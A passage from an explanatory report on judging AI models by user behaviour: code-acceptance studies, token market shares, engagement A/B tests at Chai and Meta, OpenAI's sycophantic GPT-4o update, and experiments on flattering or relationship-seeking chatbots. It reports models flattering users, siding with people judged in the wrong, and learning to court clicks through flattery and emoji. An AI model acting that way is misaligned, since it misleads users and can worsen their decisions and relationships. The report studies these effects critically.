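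The evidence for that reversal is weak. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and neither the gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models (p = 0.19) nor the larger model's time saving (p = 0.12) was statistically significant. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed. Still, more than half of the comments on the larger model's autocomplete said it lacked context, for example because it suggested code in the wrong programming language. Mozannar and colleagues also note that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it.

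The two studies seem to disagree about survival because they measured different outcomes. In both, acceptance correlated with how helpful people found the assistant. Only Mozannar and colleagues timed the work, and they found that acceptance was a poor guide to how long it took. The models in both studies are now outdated, and the studies cover suggestions of a few lines, whereas coding agents now write whole features. The maker of an agent can measure how much of its code remains in a project after a week, or how often the user's next request is a complaint. Both measures still have the problem described in the table of edits, because users don't delete or complain about bugs they haven't found.

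### Acceptance as a vote

Showing two suggestions at once is one way to stop the frequency of suggestions from distorting a comparison. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that displays completions from two models, one above the other. Programmers can press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. The platform counts each acceptance as a pairwise vote. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 11,604 votes from 1,642 people on ten language models.

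The design removes some influences on acceptance that are unrelated to quality. The extension puts the two completions in random order and shows neither until both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage. Speed still affects the number of votes, because people accept less often when they have to wait. Chi and colleagues therefore favoured faster pairs of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Even so, they collected only about one vote for every 390 suggestions served.

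The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, and at 0.10 or less with three fixed coding benchmarks. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference from the benchmarks to their users' more realistic work, which was mostly editing existing files, while many benchmarks consist of short, self-contained puzzles. That is plausible, and the order of the models did shift more between kinds of task than between programming languages. But a correlation across ten models is very imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0 to 0.9.

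These votes are more realistic than votes in a chat window, since people cast them on their own code. But the median programmer chose within seven seconds, usually too soon to have run anything. Chi and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the code persists, which would show whether the winning completion was still better after testing.

### More code, but how much more software?

Companies often judge AI tools by larger units of work, such as pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and merge. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose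 by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

Not all of that increase is clearly due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.46 times. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, so it could reflect AI or something else. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

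The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise, which looks like evidence that quality held up. But colleagues were also checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. This matters because a revert requires someone to find the fault:

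share reverted = share with a serious fault × chance that someone finds the fault and reverts the change

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault and developers find and revert half of the faulty ones. The share of changes reverted is then 2%. If faults rise to 6% but developers catch only a third, the share is still 2%. In practice, developers would discover some serious faults without review because the product would break. He and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion. They treat the data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects and later maintenance problems do not show up in reverts.

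Their study also shows that such counts are weak evidence about particular models. Anthropic released three major coding models during the period, and AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of the releases. The estimates were imprecise, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and they would miss any benefit that reached everyone at once. A company ranking the three models by pull requests would have faced the same problems.

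Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further down the chain, from lines of code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, the combined estimates were:

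| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks, because AI speeds up writing code but people still have to review, combine and publish it. Someone who judged the tools by lines of code would conclude that they had transformed software development, when the rise in releases suggests a useful but moderate improvement.

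Use of the software rose even less. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing an earlier decline. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for new apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data exclude software that companies build for their own use.

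Final outcomes, such as an app's downloads, matter more to the public than direct output, such as lines of code, but they are less useful for comparing models. Downloads depend on the app's idea, marketing and competitors, so even a large difference between two models might barely affect them. The number of lines of code responds immediately to a change of model, but a model can increase it by writing longer code than necessary. The number of completed and tested tasks is a reasonable compromise, because it is close enough to the model's work to show a difference and still requires the code to do something.

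### What OpenRouter's token counts record

Market share is a different kind of behavioural evidence, since it shows which models people choose and often pay for. The best-known public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter served over 5 million developers and offered more than 300 models in December 2025. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process, counting both the text customers send and the text models return.

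A token count measures the volume of text, not the number of satisfied customers or completed tasks. If a coding agent sends 50,000 tokens with each request and a translation app sends 500, one agent request counts as much as a hundred translations. A model that needs three attempts to fix a bug also uses more tokens than one that fixes it the first time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that programming accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens, so the overall ranking is largely a ranking of coding models. The paper's data end in December 2025, and the leading models have changed since, but the influences it measured are likely to persist.

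Price is the clearest of these influences. Anyone can host an open model, so several companies often sell access to the same one at different prices. This makes for a convenient test, because the model's abilities are essentially the same whoever hosts it. The researchers used a regression of the form

log(tokens) = −1.11 × log(price) − 0.13 × log(delay) + other terms

The delay is the time before the answer begins, and the other terms account for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. By this estimate, a host that cuts its price by 10% processes about 12% more tokens, and one that doubles its delay processes about 9% fewer, but neither change improves the answers.

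Some of that response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. The software chooses a host, partly by price, unless the developer picks one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate mixes these automatic choices with deliberate ones. Developers can also name a fallback model for OpenRouter to use under set conditions, so some tokens go to a customer's second choice.

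Free offers can have much larger effects. In late August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, and made it free in Roo Code, a popular coding app. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens. Use of the other leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, continued on its earlier path, which suggests that Grok Code Fast 1 mostly added new use. A ranking by share doesn't show whether a new model added use or took it from others. If a model processes 20 billion of a platform's 100 billion daily tokens and a free rival then adds 25 billion, the first model's share falls from 20% to 16% even though its own use hasn't dropped.

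Sonnet 4's own launch in May 2025 is better evidence of preference. The new model cost nearly the same as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and came from the same company. Use of the older model immediately fell by about as much as use of the new one rose. Price can't explain that switch, so many developers probably expected or found the new model to be better. Some kept using 3.7, perhaps because it suited their application or they saw no reason to change a product that worked.

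### Habit, heavy users and good-enough models

The effect of habit is hard to measure. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where about half of the firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. This could be inertia, since a firm that changes models has to test its product again, but it could equally be that firms had tried the alternatives and chosen the best. On OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, developers did so quickly. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had been released by February of that year.

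A few large customers can also move the ranking. An app's developer usually chooses the model for all its users, so one decision can shift billions of tokens. Outsiders can't always trace such a shift to its source. OpenRouter lists the top apps for each model, but Fradkin noted in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that some apps don't let it display their usage. Ranking models by number of customers would reduce the influence of large ones, since each would count only once.

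Many customers also buy a model that is good enough instead of the best one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues compared usage with the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens went to models that scored about 0.44 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Someone who translates product descriptions may gain nothing from a model that can solve hard mathematics problems, so that model's low share of translation is weak evidence of its ability.

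A chart of benchmark scores against token counts can show no relationship even when customers care about ability. Such charts often include only the most-used models. A weak model gets onto that list mainly by being cheap or free, while a strong one can get there despite a high price. The stronger models on the list therefore tend to cost more, and their higher prices can offset the usage their ability attracts. A fairer comparison would look at models with similar prices and speeds, for one kind of task, and include those that few people use.

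Price doesn't fully explain market share either. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same Intelligence Index score, yet they processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues suggest that the index may miss abilities that customers value, or that customers may be paying for reputation, privacy or support. In the first case, market share would be a useful correction to benchmarks. In the second, it would partly measure trust in the seller. A blind comparison on the customers' own tasks could distinguish between these explanations, which token counts can't do.

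## Choosing models by A/B tests on engagement

OpenRouter's token counts partly reflect price and reputation, because customers know which model they are paying for. A company that runs its own chatbot can avoid this with an A/B test, because users don't choose their model and usually don't know which one they have. If one group uses the product more than the other, by more than chance would explain, the model is the reason. Companies often judge these tests by engagement and retention, and Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all used them to decide which model people get.

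### From random assignment to a decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model makes people more likely to return the next day. Before the test, it decides what to measure, how many users to include and what result would justify a release. Software then randomly assigns each user to the old or the new model for the whole test. If users switched between models, the company couldn't tell which one made them return. Both groups use the product on the same days, so a holiday or a rival's launch affects them equally.

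At the end, the company compares the two return rates. It also checks "guardrail" measures that must not get worse, such as cost and the time before an answer appears. Microsoft recommends checking speed and reliability earlier, by loading a new feature's software inside the product without showing users anything.

The number of users depends on the smallest improvement the company wants to be able to detect. For a share such as next-day return, the standard formula is

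users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the return rates with the old and new models. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. To detect a rise from 50% to 50.5%, the company needs

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.249975) / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

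users in each group, or roughly 160,000. Because the formula squares the difference, halving it quadruples the number of users:

| Rise in next-day return from 50% | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

On a product with 100 million daily users, a half-point rise in the return rate means 500,000 more people coming back. If a test with 160,000 users per group finds return rates of 50.0% with the old model and 50.6% with the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 0.25 to 0.95 percentage points. The company can be fairly sure that the new model brings more people back, but it can't tell whether the gain is small or large.

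The formula assumes a single comparison. If the company tests five candidates that are exactly as good as the old model, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is roughly 10%. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one also produces more false alarms. Testing the winner again with new users would expose most of these false alarms.

### Results that may not last

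People may use a new model more just because it is new. Suppose it raises messages per user by 6% in the first week, 2% in the second and not at all after that. A seven-day test would show a 6% gain. Microsoft recommends tracking retention to detect this novelty effect. Testing only on new users avoids part of the problem, because they have no older version to compare the model with, but the result may not apply to people who have used the product for a year.

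A short test can also underrate a good model. A model that solves a problem in one answer instead of five will probably reduce the number of messages at first. Its advantage appears only later, if users bring it more of their problems.

Measuring 30-day retention takes at least 30 days, and each user has to stay with the same model throughout. Companies therefore look for early measures that can stand in for long-term retention. A correlation between the two across users doesn't show that raising the early measure will raise retention. People who send hearts to a chatbot may stay longer because they were more enthusiastic from the start, in which case a model that attracts more hearts won't necessarily keep anyone longer. Better evidence would come from past A/B tests in which the models that raised the early measure also raised retention.

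### Chai's early tests

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an early account of Chai's methods, compares an early measure with retention.

The researchers added a small reward model to a chatbot based on GPT-J 6B, an open model that is now long outdated. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. Nobody had to label the training data by hand. One version of the reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether she would refrain from pressing the button for a new reply, and a third whether both would happen. A 30-day test on new users compared all three with the same chatbot without a reward model:

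| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that chose by conversation length would have picked the version that did least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the other two versions is uncertain, but the first version probably does rank last.

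Chai usually screened new versions by the weaker measure, conversation length, in a test of about twelve hours. Only versions that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day retention test, a rule that could easily have eliminated the second version. The paper's summary links a gain of up to 70% in conversation length to the 30% gain in retention, but the version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

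Speed also affected the results. An artificial delay of one second reduced conversation length by 3%, and a delay of two seconds reduced it by 6.1%. A model that writes better replies can therefore lose an A/B test because it takes longer to write them.

A year later Chai used retention and engagement to compare whole models. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the best performer was a blend of three small models, with one chosen at random to write each reply. Over 30 days it did better on both measures than GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model. The paper concludes that the blend offers better conversations, which is reasonable for an entertainment app. But the blend wouldn't necessarily be better at drafting a tenant's letter, where a long conversation may mean that the early drafts were wrong.

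Lu and colleagues also found that Vicuna, one of the three small models, kept fewer users than the blend at first but lost them more slowly. If this had continued, Vicuna would eventually have kept more users than the blend, so the choice between them could depend on how long the test ran.

### Meta's test of Love reactions

For Meta's general assistant, Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction, a signal that arrives within seconds. They picked it because its meaning is clear and because a large service collects enough of these reactions for training, even though they are rare. The Love reaction was also more strongly associated with retention than the thumbs-up was, but that association came from comparing users, so it has the weakness described above.

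The live test compared three versions of the same model. The reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The predicted Love reaction had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

The heaviest weight produced the 28% rise in hearts and the 16% fall in helpfulness. The lighter weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy balance. Safety scores fell by a similar amount with both weights. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100, and the test provides little information about the people who read the rest.

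The smaller gain is also less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7% suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One person sends many prompts, and someone who has given one heart is probably more likely to give another. If this raised the variance of the results by just 17%, the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance rose much more.

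The model's tone changed most. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers from both versions trained on hearts included about half as many follow-up questions, partly because the models had learned to include a goodbye instead. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict than hearts, and they don't report whether more people came back.

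They also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. For example, a cheerful letter could score as well with the wrong date as with the right one.

### Fifteen generations of Meta's character models

Meta optimised for engagement more systematically in AI Studio, which lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind it, starting from Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after it, the last in March 2025.

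Developers can't train a model directly on engagement, because they can only measure engagement after people have used the model. Meta therefore paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two responses. It trained a reward model on their choices, used the reward model to train the next chat model, and then tested that chat model on live users. Meta used conversations with the new model as material for the next round.

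Each live test lasted seven days and typically gave the new model to 10% of users, with another 10% as the comparison group. Nie and colleagues used two measures:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total engagement in the group / number of users with any engagement

The paper mentions messages sent as an example of what depth can count. Someone who chats on three of the seven days contributes 3/7 to breadth, and someone who never chats contributes zero. Depth leaves out people who never chat, so it can be misleading unless it is read together with breadth. Suppose 40 light users send 5 messages each and 20 heavy users send 50 each, so depth is 20. If a new model drives away half the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 27.5, although breadth falls and people send 8% fewer messages in total.

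These were the results for the eight public versions. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version to the old one, first on ordinary users' conversations and then on those of internal testers:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model wins, users | Reward-model wins, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
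| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as positive on both measures, but their detailed figures are slightly less favourable because V8's estimate for breadth was just below zero. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) made statistically significant gains on both. This is still a strong record. The calculation is also sounder than the one for Love reactions because it uses each user's total instead of treating messages from the same user as independent.

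Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. V9 introduced images on request, which in a separate test raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole update did. In V10 the model began sending images without being asked, and Nie and colleagues describe this as the main reason for V10's gain.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement lasted. If every one-week gain had persisted, the eight results would multiply to a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Nie and colleagues show a rising trend in overall engagement and say that model updates account for only part of it. Meta could have measured the lasting effect by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for the whole period.

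### The version that failed

V12 had the highest reward-model score on ordinary users' conversations, yet breadth barely changed and depth fell by a statistically significant 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training had pushed the chat model toward unusual responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably. The low score on internal testers' conversations was a warning, because a real improvement should have raised that score too.

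They responded with a rule that a new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. They say that later versions followed it, but V14 won 68.1% on ordinary users' conversations and made the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded the limit and did well. A second reward model, which compares two responses directly, put V14 at 64.0%. The gap between the two reward models' scores looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. But there was only one failure, so there is little evidence for either rule.

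Meta used several other guards against overfitting:

- *Separate prompts.* The conversations used to evaluate a model never appeared in its training data.
- *Checks on style.* Staff tracked features such as length, lists and emoji, in case the reward model was favouring them over substance. Removing emoji from the responses before scoring them wasn't enough. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during one training run, because the model copied them from earlier messages in the conversation.
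- *Limits on user signals.* Meta trained models to predict thumbs, hearts and whether the user would continue, but did not use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It used two of them, for thumbs-up and continuing, only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

The last safeguard is needed because of how people click. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, among thanks and compliments, so a model can get a higher score through flattery. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, also get a different mix of clicks, so the predictor can learn to base its scores on the topic rather than the quality of the response.

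Engagement tests don't show how a model's other abilities change. From V8 to V14, the model's score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge rose slightly. The loss may not matter to people chatting with a fictional character, but Meta knew about it only because it also ran fixed tests. A 19.4% rise in depth also doesn't show whether people were better off. Because depth is an average, the rise could come mostly from a small number of heavy users.

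### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an A/B test leading to a bad release is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published an explanation within days. Newspapers later reported further details from current and former staff, many of them unnamed, some of which are not in OpenAI's account.

According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two responses, and OpenAI turned their choices into training data for GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". OpenAI also used similar comparisons to calculate an internal "win rate" for judging models.

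Before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But Arena's voters liked an anonymous version far more than OpenAI had expected. Someone who worked on the model told the Journal that the approach produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

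OpenAI doesn't mention LUPO in its own account. It says the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

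Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests that followed, four employees said, users preferred the responses of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI gives fewer details. It says that its small A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and that the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

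In both accounts, some testers had doubts about the model, but the accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible if those discussions never became a formal test result, but the warning is much clearer in the newspaper's version.

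OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and that it launched the update because of the users' response. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night the company changed the model's system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users.

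Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, called GG inside the company, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. If GG was also the comparison in the A/B test, the test compared HH with a model that was already somewhat sycophantic. Such a comparison can show that the new version is more popular, but not that either version is acceptable.

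### What the test measured

None of these accounts gives reason to think the A/B test mismeasured users' behaviour. People in the test probably preferred HH and returned to it more often. The complaints after its release don't contradict this, because the people who complain loudest aren't a random sample, and flattery that is pleasant in one answer can become irritating after a hundred. Daily return is better evidence of HH's popularity than the thumbs ratings, because none of the accounts describes daily return as a training reward.

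The test did not measure whether the popular answers were also good ones. Suppose a tenant tells ChatGPT she plans to stop paying rent until her landlord mends the boiler. One model warns her that she could face eviction. The other praises her courage and offers to write the letter. She may well prefer the second and return the next day for more help, and the test would count both her preference and her return as successes. It would miss an eviction notice that arrived weeks after it ended. Unlike ordinary A/B tests, controlled studies of sycophancy and of heavy chatbot use have looked at such effects directly.

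OpenAI needed a separate test for sycophancy, since adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped. By its own account, it had no such test in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI lacked one even though it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI's testers noticed something that the numbers didn't show. Nobody has published how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well, so this doesn't mean that testers should always overrule an A/B test. But a company can check a specific doubt within days. If testers suspect that a model praises bad ideas, for example, the company can give it a set of bad ideas and see how it responds.

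### Engagement targets after the rollback

The Journal reports that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and put more resources into the problem. The company also says it adjusted training to keep user feedback from influencing later models too much, and it changed its release rules. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was designed to be less effusive. Many users disliked its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

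A second "code orange", in October, was about growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

On 1 December Altman followed with a "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed that he had called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and for delays to other projects. The Journal's report adds that he asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should top rankings such as Arena's. According to the report, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from using them. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI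 balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

The memos show that OpenAI still cared about engagement after the rollback, but not that it chose any particular model to increase engagement. A company can also raise daily use without flattering anyone. The Journal reports that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable and wanted users to discover features it already had. A count of daily active users would not show whether growth came from these improvements or from a more flattering model.

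## Evidence on whether people prefer responses that are good for them

A flattering model that attracts users is a problem only if the flattery is bad for them. Since 2025, several experiments have measured both how much people like a chatbot's answers and how those answers affect their decisions, mood or relationships. Other researchers have looked for similar effects in the logs of deployed chatbots, where samples can be much larger but users aren't randomly assigned to a model.

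### Agreement in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which people ask a chatbot about a conflict they are in. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

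The 51% figure is hard to interpret because the test contains only posts that Reddit users judged against the poster. Every disagreement therefore counts as leniency, and a model that guessed at random would score about 50%. A second test compared the models with human advisers on 3,027 general requests for advice. The humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate appears to be 47 percentage points higher. But the models' rate excludes answers without an explicit verdict, which left only 885 of the requests for the typical model.

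The experiments on people are more informative. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they were the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts, then read an AI answer that either supported them or agreed with Reddit that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers assigned participants at random to a model that agreed or one that disagreed, and published their plans in advance. Agreement had these effects, in points on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust):

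| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its moral character | +0.61 | +0.45 |

Willingness to repair, measured by three questions about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour, fell by 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. In both, quality ratings rose by 9% and the intention to return by 13%. Quality ratings, trust and intention to return all favoured the agreeing model. Agreement between user signals is therefore weak evidence that a response is good for the user, because the same flattery can raise all of them.

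Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in *Science*, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. They showed 801 people identical answers but told some that a person had written them. People trusted the answers more if they thought a person wrote them, but agreeing answers reduced their willingness to repair the conflict about equally either way. Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery. In the earlier version, those who talked to the agreeing model described it as objective or fair about as often as the others did.

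The main weakness is that the live chats had no neutral model for comparison. The researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral answers as approval, which makes a fair middle option hard to design.

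Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats. A model instructed to condemn the user may have made some blameless people more willing to apologise, in which case the other group's lower willingness was the better outcome. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, since Reddit users had judged the poster wrong, but participants had no real relationship at stake. Both experiments also measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone apologised or came back to the chatbot.

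### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the desire to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. A vote or a thumbs-up mostly reflects liking, while a return the next day reflects wanting, so retention can rise without people enjoying the product more.

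Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. With it they made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed emotion and tried to build a relationship. They assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to one version each. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier chats.

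After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen by 0.19. At those rates, the gap would have closed in just over two more weeks, though we can't tell from the study whether the trend would have continued. A seven-day A/B test would have covered only the first five of these weekday sessions, when the gap was still around 10 points.

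Participants liked the moderately warm version most, and the warmest one less. Kirk and colleagues also asked how helpful each conversation had been, and the warm and cold versions scored almost the same throughout the month. So participants did not mistake friendliness for usefulness when asked about each, but a single thumbs-up doesn't let users rate the two separately.

Signs of wanting followed a different pattern. People who had used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap widened during the month. At the end of the month, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no such effect in a separate experiment where people used the chatbot only once.

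This part of the evidence is weaker than the evidence that liking declined. Sadness rose for every version, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers also looked for behavioural signs of attachment by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. Although 44% did so, the share was not significantly higher on average for the warm versions than for the cold ones. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people who had used the chatbot once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. Because the study required a chat every weekday, it couldn't measure whether people would have returned by choice.

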